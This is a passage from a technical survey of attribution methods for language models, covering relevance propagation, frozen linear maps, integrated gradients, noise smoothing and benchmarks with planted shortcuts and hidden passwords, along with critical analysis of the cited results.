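|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
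| ALTI-Logit | not run | not run | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The altered gradients find the subject much more often than plain Input×Gradient, which does no better than chance in GPT-2 Small. The best method differs between model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Even the best methods spread their scores widely, and none put as much as 41% of its positive relevance on the subject in any model. In Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP put 38.7% there, compared with 22.1% for LRP, 18.3% for Input×Gradient and 12.7% for random scores.

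These results show no consistent effect of depth. Every method except the gradient norm did better on GPT-2 XL (48 layers) than on GPT-2 Small (12 layers), but every method did worse on BERT large (24 layers) than on BERT base (12 layers). The models in each pair also differ in width.

The test assumes that the subject is the right answer, whatever the model uses. You et al. instead compared scores with the effect of masking each token from attention, using a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP with constant attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25.

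On the short reviews, the method that discards queries and keys estimated the effects of removal better. You et al. switched AttnLRP to constant attention one layer at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12. They attribute AttnLRP's weaker results to its linear approximation of softmax. But holding attention constant also removes the halving rule for the product of attention weights and values, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

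When tokens were removed cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and constant attention did better on the long ones. A method that ranks tokens well for joint removal may still poorly predict the effect of removing a single token, as with the altered gradients of Edin and colleagues.

### Relevance in place of the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, applies the same idea to internal components. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with a vector of LRP coefficients $\rho$:

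$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}}=(a'-a)\cdot\rho$$

Multiplying each activation by its coefficient gives its relevance. In the transformer version, a backward pass computes the coefficients while holding attention weights, normalisation scales and the gates inside activation functions constant. This pass also halves the gradient wherever a layer multiplies two vectors together. RelP needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

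Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

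This is evidence that depth alone does not explain the lost correlation. Both calculations use the same 36 layers, and changing how the backward pass handles a few operations recovers nearly all of the correlation. The pattern also fits the toy model of Kramár and colleagues, in which holding the normalisation scale constant works better when a whole vector is replaced and its direction changes.

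A correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, though. Estimates that were all half the true value would have a correlation of 1, and a few very bad estimates could bring the correlation close to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is particularly unreliable at the first feed-forward layer. Such outliers may also explain some of the gap in the larger model.

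Freezing operations does not help with every component. GIM makes similar changes to the backward pass but usually did worse than attribution patching for single heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list having to choose suitable rules for each model as a limitation.

They also used RelP to find small sets of features that handle subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They kept only those features active and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The sets from RelP did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path and needed ten steps.

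### Exact linear maps at one input

If one freezes every non-linear operation at its value for a given prompt, the rest of the network is linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for six families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The frozen parts were the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the gates in the feed-forward layers. The result is a matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and together they reproduce the model's final vector before the conversion to logits:

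$$y=\sum_i J_i^+\,x_i$$

The ordinary Jacobian does not satisfy this equation, for the same reason that Input×Gradient scores do not generally sum to the output. With the frozen Jacobian, the relative error was about $10^{-6}$ at single precision and $10^{-3}$ at half precision, about what rounding would cause. The method requires layers without bias terms, and many open models have such layers.

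Golden used these matrices to study what the model computes for a prompt. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few directions account for most of each matrix, and several correspond to possible next words such as "most" and "one".

The title calls the models locally linear, but the equation holds only at the exact input used to compute the matrices and, as Golden states, not in the surrounding neighbourhood. For example, the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, equals 2.858 at $x=3$. Freezing the sigmoid there gives a line through zero that matches this value, but its slope is 0.953, while the function's true gradient is 1.088.

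| $x$ falls from 3 to | True change | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from the frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | −0.109 | −0.109 | −0.095 |
| 0 | −2.858 | −3.264 | −2.858 |
| −1 | −3.127 | −4.352 | −3.810 |

The gradient is more accurate for a small change. The frozen map is exact when the input is set to zero, because the function is zero there, but it fails for other replacements because the sigmoid changes. With several inputs, it can also fail when only one of them is set to zero, as in the earlier example where holding the normalisation scale constant hid the effect of removing $x_2$.

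Attention can cause larger errors. In the saturated example, suppose the first token has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. If the first token is replaced with one that has the same value but a key that matches the query only as well as the second token's, the head's output falls from 0.982 to 0.5. The frozen map predicts no change because the value is the same.

An exact match at one input is also a weak test of the scores, because many linear maps produce one. For a product $u\cdot v=6$, one can freeze $v$ and give all 6 to $u$, freeze $u$ and give all 6 to $v$, or give 3 to each, and all three reproduce the output. Golden freezes the SiLU factor in each gated layer and lets the other factor vary. Freezing the other factor instead would reproduce the same output but could give the input tokens quite different scores.

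Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, use the same kind of freezing to show how interpretable features inside a model influence one another on a particular prompt. To make these influences linear, Anthropic's researchers replace the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for that prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. To check a graph's predictions, the researchers change features in the original model and run it again.

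## Averaging gradients over a path or a neighbourhood

A frozen linear map reproduces the output at a single input. Averaging ordinary gradients over many inputs can also give scores that sum to the output. These inputs may lie along a path that ends at the prompt or be scattered around it.

### Integrated gradients

The best-known path method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for images and text. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. It moves every entry from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

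$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. A token's score is usually the sum over the entries of its embedding.

Adding up the scores of all the entries gives the integral of $\nabla f\cdot(x-x')$, which is the slope of the output along the path. Integrating a slope gives the total change, so

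$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It means that the total has no remainder.

In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, the score gap falls from 4 to 0 and the starting slope predicts a change of −0.071. The slopes at the midpoints of four equal steps are 0.028, 0.070, 0.149 and 0.235. Multiplying their average by −4 gives −0.483, close to the true change of −0.482.

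The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step nearer the input. With a baseline of 0, this gives a total of 0.364 for four steps and 0.459 for twenty, which is still 5% too small. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend adding steps if it does not match. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly non-linear.

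They also wrote that saturation causes gradients to focus on irrelevant features, an early version of the claim that irrelevant inputs score highly. If the gradient at an important feature is close to zero, other features can rank above it even when their gradients are small. Their evidence was a visual comparison of attribution maps for images, including one of a fireboat.

Unlike the propagation rules in the previous section, integrated gradients depends only on the function, not on its implementation. For the product $2\times3\times4=24$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each factor a score of 8, whatever the order of multiplication.

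### Exact totals with misleading shares

The total can be exact even when individual scores are poor estimates of the effect of removing one token. In the table, 0 means a token is absent, and the baseline is $(0,0)$. Every function rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input.

| Function | Input | Integrated gradients | Fall in $f$ when each token alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
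| $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| $x_2-3x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| $\min(x_1,\;x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first row the output needs both tokens, and in the second either one is enough. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases. Equal shares are a reasonable way to divide joint credit, but they don't predict the effect of removing one token.

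The third row is worse, because the first token does not affect the output for any real text. When $x_1$ is 0 or 1, the function equals $x_2$. It depends on $x_1$ only between those values, which do not correspond to any text, yet this dependence gives the first token half of the credit. Real embeddings have the same problem, because training does not constrain the model's behaviour between a zero vector and a word's embedding.

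The last row comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over both orders of switching the inputs on and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

Other paths also give exact totals. If the path for $x_1x_2$ raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the first token scores 0 and the second scores 1, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is absent. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. Sarpong and Commey point out that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods in advance, so the scores still depend on assumptions.

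The choice of baseline affects the scores even in a linear model, where the path makes no difference. In the linear model of "a dull film", the word "a" scores 0 when the baseline is a zero embedding and −2 when it is "this". For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They acknowledge that the zero embedding is not a valid input.

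Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object to a black baseline for images because most classifiers have seen few images like it, and because dark pixels get almost no score when $x_i-x'_i$ is close to zero. A random-noise baseline is also unlike the training images, and they suspect that no baseline suits every input.

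### Large gradients near the zero baseline

An example from a language model shows how much the start of the path can matter. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 1B a sentence in which "Columbia" seemed to lead the model to predict "liberal". The gradient norm at the actual prompt highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients with a zero baseline obscured it and gave disproportionate scores to the earliest tokens.

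Liu and colleagues then examined the gradients along the path. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradient norms were large enough to dominate the average, and they fell roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the highest norms. The pattern matched the gradient norm at the prompt only near the end of the path.

They attribute the high early scores to attention sinks, where language models attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of meaning. Normalisation may also contribute, though they did not test this. In the earlier example, $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$, the gradient is ten times as large at $(0.3,0.4)$ as at $(3,4)$. It keeps growing as the vector shrinks, and the small constant inside normalisation layers stops this growth only when the vector is very short.

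This result comes from one sentence, and Liu and colleagues used meaning to judge which word was decisive. Still, the path average gave the seemingly irrelevant tokens higher scores than a single gradient did, even though its total has no linearisation error.

### Scores from a single point

Liu and colleagues also compared methods on a larger scale. Their own three scores, which they call Jacobian Scopes, use only the gradient at the prompt. Let $y$ be the model's final vector after normalisation, and let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. Each score is

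$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t\rVert$$

where the direction $v$ determines which aspect of the output the score explains:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of the output matrix for the target token. This is the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a tiny change to $y$ alters the whole distribution over next tokens the most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses $y/\lVert y\rVert$. Lengthening $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident.

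For Fisher Scope, let $W$ be the output matrix and $p$ the vector of next-token probabilities. The direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$F=W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$$

The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, changes by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top J_t^\top FJ_t\,\delta$ for a small change $\delta$ in the embedding. The network's curvature does not appear in this formula because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$. The formula is accurate for tiny changes but is not guaranteed to be accurate for a token replacement.

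The evaluation used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Averaging their results over six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters gives:

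| Method | LAMBADA | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.53 | 1.17 |

For each model and dataset, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best established gradient method. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.03 to 0.16. One case was inconclusive, and integrated gradients was better in the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B. That advantage disappeared when they replaced tokens with padding instead of zero vectors, so it may have depended on using the same replacement for the baseline and the test.

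The winning Scope was always Fisher or Temperature. Semantic Scope, which explains the same logit as the established methods, beat Input×Gradient in six cases and lost to it in six. The gain therefore seems to come from explaining the whole distribution rather than from using the gradient at a single point. Choosing the best of three Scopes after seeing the results also slightly favours the Scopes.

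The test still counts against integrated gradients, which did worse than Input×Gradient in seven cases, better in three, and tied to two decimal places in two. But Liu and colleagues scored both methods by the length of a vector of contributions rather than by the signed sum of the contributions. This discards the exact total and the distinction between tokens that raise the output and those that lower it. They also used only 20 points along the path, placed as in the original formula.

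### Adding noise to the input

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input rather than along a path. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to an image many times, compute the gradient each time and take the average:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With enough samples, the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed function, $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)]$, whose value at each point is the average of $f$ over the surrounding neighbourhood. This smoothing removes fluctuations much narrower than $\sigma$ but keeps wider ones.

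For example, let

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sin(2x)+0.05\sin(40x)$$

The second term is small but steep, and contributes two-thirds of the slope at $x=0$. Raising $x$ to 0.3 changes $f$ by 0.255.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope of $f_\sigma$ at $x=0$ | Estimated change for a step of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The noise must be large enough to average out the rapid fluctuation but small enough to preserve the slow change being measured. The best scale depends on the function and on the size of the replacement.

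Smilkov and colleagues saw such fluctuations in an image classifier, where the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially between two images that looked identical to a person. They found that SmoothGrad's maps were clearest with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They compared maps for 200 images by eye and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients, but they acknowledge that the sharper maps may have another cause.

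Goh and colleagues use shattered gradients to explain why the added noise can't be too small. The samples must reach many different linear regions for the gradient's fluctuations to cancel, but stay close enough to the input for a Taylor expansion to be useful. Their method, SmoothTaylor, averages $(x_i-z_i)\,\partial f(z)/\partial x_i$ over random points $z$ near the input. They report less noisy image maps than with integrated gradients. But if the noise is centred on the input and $f$ is linear, this average tends to zero as samples are added, even for important features. With many samples, the remaining score depends on the curvature of $f$, so it measures something different from a gradient.

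Noise can also move the input outside the range the model was trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that up to about 13% of SmoothGrad's samples, or the equivalent probability mass, fall outside the valid range for images. Almost any noise added to a word embedding produces a vector that matches no word, so the averaged function $f_\sigma$ reflects the model's output on inputs that it never receives as text.

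### Paths made for text

Several methods are designed to keep the path closer to real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path through points near actual word embeddings. This method did better than integrated gradients on sentiment datasets with several language models. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), Sinha Roy and Kundu propose another such path and report improvements on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering.

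Even if each point is close to a word, the words together may not make a sensible sentence. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) criticises the 2021 method because the intermediate sentences it produces can differ in meaning from the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from a baseline to its actual embedding, while the other words stay unchanged. Where possible, the baseline is the "mask" token, which some models learn during training as a stand-in for missing words.

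Only one token moves, so by completeness the contributions from its embedding entries sum to the finite effect of replacing that token with the mask. If the baseline for each token were zero, the method would reproduce the last column of the earlier table. It would correctly give the irrelevant token in the third row a score of 0, but the tokens' scores would no longer sum to the joint effect, and two redundant tokens would both score 0.

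It also means the path is unnecessary if one only wants a signed score for the whole token. Replacing the token and running the model once gives the same number without gradients. This is occlusion, the input version of activation patching.

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) independently compared attribution methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They masked random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score and measured how the prediction changed. They then repeated the test, keeping parts in proportion to the score instead of masking them. The table gives the average logarithm of each method's result relative to random scores, so higher is better.

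| Method | Short facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Averaging over a path again brought no consistent benefit. The sequential version helped only on biographies, where the model continued a text instead of giving a single answer. Its scores differ from occlusion scores, perhaps because the implementations use different replacements or combine embedding entries differently.

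The results in the middle column may be unreliable. For eight of the ten methods that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested on related words, the results for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are identical, which suggests a copying error. If the 9B results are left out, integrated gradients moves slightly ahead of Input×Gradient, at 2.44 compared with 2.36.

### Paths for finding circuits

Researchers also use path averages to find circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$. It multiplies the change in $u$'s output between two prompts by the gradient at $v$'s input:

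$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $L$ is the measure of the model's behaviour. If saturation makes the gradient zero, the score is also zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the gradient with its average over blends of the two prompts. The baseline is a real prompt rather than a zero vector, though the blends still don't correspond to actual text.

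EAP-IG takes much less computation than Zhang and Wang's path integration, which needed separate gradients for every attention head. It blends the whole prompt, and each backward pass gives gradients for all the connections. Hanna and colleagues report that the resulting circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully than those from EAP, even when both contain many of the components researchers had found by hand.

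In exchange, the score for each connection is no longer guaranteed to equal its exact effect. The average gradient reflects all the components changing together, and a component's output may not change at a constant rate as the prompts are blended. Suppose $L=u^2$ and $u=t^2$, where $t$ is the fraction of the way from one prompt to the other. The true change in $L$ is 1, but the average gradient is $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt=\tfrac23$, and multiplying it by the total change in $u$, which is 1, gives only $\tfrac23$.

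EAP-GP, a 2025 variant, replaces the straight path with an adaptive one that follows the difference between the gradients on the two prompts to avoid saturated regions. This should recover connections that a straight path misses because their gradients are close to zero along most of it, but the scores then depend on the chosen path as well as on the two prompts.

EAP-IG is still used. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find where to edit a model's knowledge, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to study why models overstate their confidence. Both give saturation in deep networks as the reason for not relying on a single gradient.

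### Smoothing the shares

A recent variant changes how to divide the output instead of changing the path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, wanted image maps that would not change much when the image changed imperceptibly. At each step along the path, they measure the change in output, $\delta f$, and give feature $i$ the share

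$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A low value concentrates it on the features with the largest gradients, and a high value makes the shares nearly equal.

Myana and colleagues found that the method ranked pixels about as well as the strongest alternatives across eleven image models. Compared with the next-best method, its maps matched objects about 24% better and were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image. They used $\tau=3$ for most of these results and did not test language models.

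Some of the stability follows from the formula. As $\tau$ grows, each of $N$ features gets a share close to $1/N$, whatever the gradients are. A map of equal shares would be perfectly stable and would sum exactly to the change in output, but it wouldn't show which features matter. Myana and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice, with accuracy highest at intermediate temperatures.

The formula also gives every feature a positive share whenever the output rises. With two features, gradients of 1 and 0 and $\tau=3$, the shares are 58% and 42%, so the second feature could receive 42% of the credit despite having no effect anywhere along the path. Ordinary integrated gradients would give it zero. Applied to text without modification, this variant could therefore assign nonzero scores to tokens that the model ignores completely.

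## Tests in which the irrelevant tokens are known

Attribution scores can sum exactly to the output and still be high for tokens that don't matter. To measure how often this happens, researchers build prompts in which they know, or have good reason to think they know, which tokens matter. On these tests, gradient scores range from almost perfect to no better than giving every token the same score, depending on the model, the type of gradient score and the measure of success.

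### Planted shortcuts

An early version of the test used text classifiers. A classifier sometimes learns a shortcut, such as labelling a film review negative because it contains "3 out of 10", and developers would like attribution scores to reveal this. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to check whether the scores do.

The researchers invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts and relabelled the copies according to a rule. Under the simplest rule, one token decides the label. Under the second, that token counts only if another invented token is also present. Under the third, the order of two tokens decides the label.

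The researchers trained one model on a mixture of original and altered texts, and another on the originals alone. When every test text contained a shortcut, the first model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second was right 50% of the time, which is chance. The first model had therefore learned the rule, and the rest of the text did not help predict the label. They then measured the share of planted tokens that appeared at the top of each method's ranking. A score of 1 means the planted tokens always came first.

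The table shows their results averaged over three datasets. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. An LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
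| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The gradient norm, which other researchers had considered unsuitable because it has no sign, identified nearly all the planted tokens in BERT. Its worst result was 0.87, on long film reviews. Even the smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so a gradient can pass through 12 layers and still identify the right tokens. The researchers suggest that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. All these results come from a single training run.

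Input×Gradient did much worse on BERT, although it uses the same gradient. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length did just as badly, with precision of about 0.4, because positive and negative entries cancel. Input×Gradient may suffer a similar cancellation because BERT normalises each token's embedding before the first layer, but this depends on where the researchers took the gradient.

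This kind of test checks only the top of the ranking. Suppose a review has 200 tokens, and a method gives the planted token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1. The method gets full marks, yet 95% of its total score falls on irrelevant tokens.

### A password hidden in unrelated text

Zhang and colleagues measured how the total score was divided. Each prompt begins with general instructions, followed by a long passage of unrelated text containing the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and ends by asking for the password. The researchers first checked that the model answered correctly, then used each method to explain the output token "Yin".

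They scaled each method's scores to sum to one and computed the hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio}=\frac{\text{score on the instructions, the password sentence and the question}}{\text{total score}}$$

They moved the password sentence from 10% to 90% of the way through the text and averaged the results. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model.

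Besides the gradient norm and Input×Gradient, Zhang and colleagues tested four methods that do not depend on a gradient at the prompt. TokenSHAP runs the model on random subsets of tokens and averages the effect of including each one. AtMan changes the attention that a token receives and measures the effect on the output. TDD converts internal vectors into vocabulary scores and tracks how those scores shift. AT2 uses ablations to learn how much each attention head's weights should count. The table gives hit ratios in per cent, and its last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimisation (ABO).

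| Method | Llama-2, 1K tokens | Llama-2, 2K | Llama-2, 3K | Llama-2, 4K | Mistral, 1K | Mistral, 10K | Qwen, 1K | Qwen, 10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 | 8.20 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 | 9.35 | 1.43 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 | 10.27 | 1.45 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 | 16.73 | 3.81 |
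| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 | 12.71 | 3.51 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 | 18.88 | 2.83 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 | 21.76 | 4.99 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 | 38.89 | 15.44 |

Every existing method put more than three quarters of its score on the unrelated text, even at 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution gets less accurate as prompts get longer.

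### Allowing for prompt length

Much of this decline occurs because longer prompts contain more distractor tokens. The Llama-2 prompts contain about 75 relevant tokens at every length, while the number of distractor tokens rises from about 925 to 3,925. If a method always gave a relevant token ten times the score of a distractor token, its hit ratio would be 45% at 1,000 tokens, 16% at 4,000 and 7% at 10,000, even though it distinguished them equally well at every length.

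Dividing each hit ratio by the hit ratio obtained with equal scores removes most of this effect. A value of 1 then means the method does no better than giving every token the same score.

| Method | Llama-2, 1K | Llama-2, 2K | Llama-2, 3K | Llama-2, 4K | Mistral, 1K | Mistral, 3K | Mistral, 5K | Mistral, 10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.53 | 2.19 | 1.78 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
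| Input×Gradient | 1.63 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| AT2 | 2.82 | 4.87 | 4.91 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 6.00 | 6.97 | 7.76 |
| ABO | 5.57 | 8.46 | 10.22 | 10.02 | 6.30 | 11.57 | 13.14 | 21.43 |

The highest possible value also rises with prompt length, from 13 at 1,000 tokens to 53 at 4,000 on Llama-2. This makes strong methods look better on long prompts but has little effect on values near 1.

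After this adjustment, the gradient scores are poor at every length but do not get steadily worse. On Mistral, Input×Gradient does best on the longest prompts. On Llama-2, it drops below equal scoring at 4,000 tokens, but those prompts nearly fill the model's 4,096-token context window. AtMan, which doesn't use gradients, also falls sharply there, from 5.07 to 2.31. When Zhang and colleagues used passwords of several tokens at the same length, Input×Gradient scored 1.08, slightly better than equal scoring. They averaged three runs but gave no error bars, so small differences from 1 mean little.

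Input×Gradient also produces negative scores, and the paper does not explain how it handled them. This choice could matter a lot in long prompts. If 3,925 distractor tokens each score +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the magnitude of their sum is typically about 0.6, because most of the scores cancel, while their absolute values sum to about 39.

### Is the linear approximation to blame?

TokenSHAP and AtMan run the model with altered inputs or attention and measure the effect, so they don't extrapolate from a slope at the prompt. They have other sources of error, such as TokenSHAP's random choice of subsets. Both still put about 80% or more of their score on distractors at 1,000 tokens, which shows that a method can misplace most of its score without using a local linear approximation.

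The linear approximation could still worsen the results. The two gradient methods had the lowest hit ratios in every setting with single-token passwords, except on Mistral at 1,000 tokens, where Input×Gradient narrowly beat TDD. But the gradient norm, one of the two, does not estimate the effect of replacing a token, so the remainder of a linear approximation cannot explain its low hit ratio.

Zhang and colleagues also published a heat map in which many high scores fall on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". They take this as a sign that existing methods do not distinguish the tokens that attract attention from those that affect the answer. The heat map comes from AT2 on a single prompt, so it does not show that gradient methods give high scores to the same tokens.

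The experiment also doesn't test the effect of depth. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, and the Qwen model has 48. Relative to equal scoring, both Input×Gradient and AT2 do worse on Qwen than on Mistral at all four lengths. Errors that accumulate with depth could explain this for Input×Gradient, but not for AT2, which doesn't use gradients. The models also differ in width and training, and either could explain the gap.

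Zhang and colleagues state that the distractors have zero causal influence on the output, but they did not test this by replacing distractor sentences and measuring the probability of "Yin". A model can give the right answer while its confidence still depends on the surrounding text. One could check this by swapping each distractor sentence for another with the same number of tokens, so that every later token keeps its position.

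Some of the tokens labeled relevant in these tests may also be irrelevant. These include the opening instructions to keep answers short, which may have little to do with which password the model gives. Because the instructions come first, any extra score that attention sinks draw to the start of a prompt can count as a hit.

### Attention bias optimisation

The idea for ABO came from prompts containing three contradictory passwords. The models usually gave the first one. When Zhang and colleagues added increasingly large numbers to the attention scores of the sentence containing the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and the answer eventually changed. They reasoned that a token matters to an answer if giving it more attention makes that answer more likely.

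ABO therefore assigns each token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$ and adds it to the token's attention score in every head and layer. It starts from random biases and takes 50 to 200 gradient steps to reduce

$$L(\alpha)=-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term favours biases that make the answer more likely. The second penalises large biases, so only a few tokens keep high scores. The learned biases are the attribution scores. Giving each head and layer its own biases did not improve the results and made the optimisation less stable.

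ABO also uses gradients, but it recalculates them after every step, so it does not rely on one linear approximation for the whole change. This may be why its hit ratios are much higher, at 15% to 45%. Another possible reason is the penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that don't help and so concentrates the total on fewer tokens. Running ABO for a single step and running it without the penalty would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report neither.

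The formula also leaves the scores partly undetermined. Lowering every bias by the same amount doesn't change the softmax or the answer's probability, but it always reduces the penalty. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the final scores depend on the starting values, the step size and when the optimisation stops. With Zhang and colleagues' usual step size of 0.01, a bias can move by only about 2 in 200 steps. They acknowledge that the results vary between runs, but attribute this to the irregular shape of the loss.

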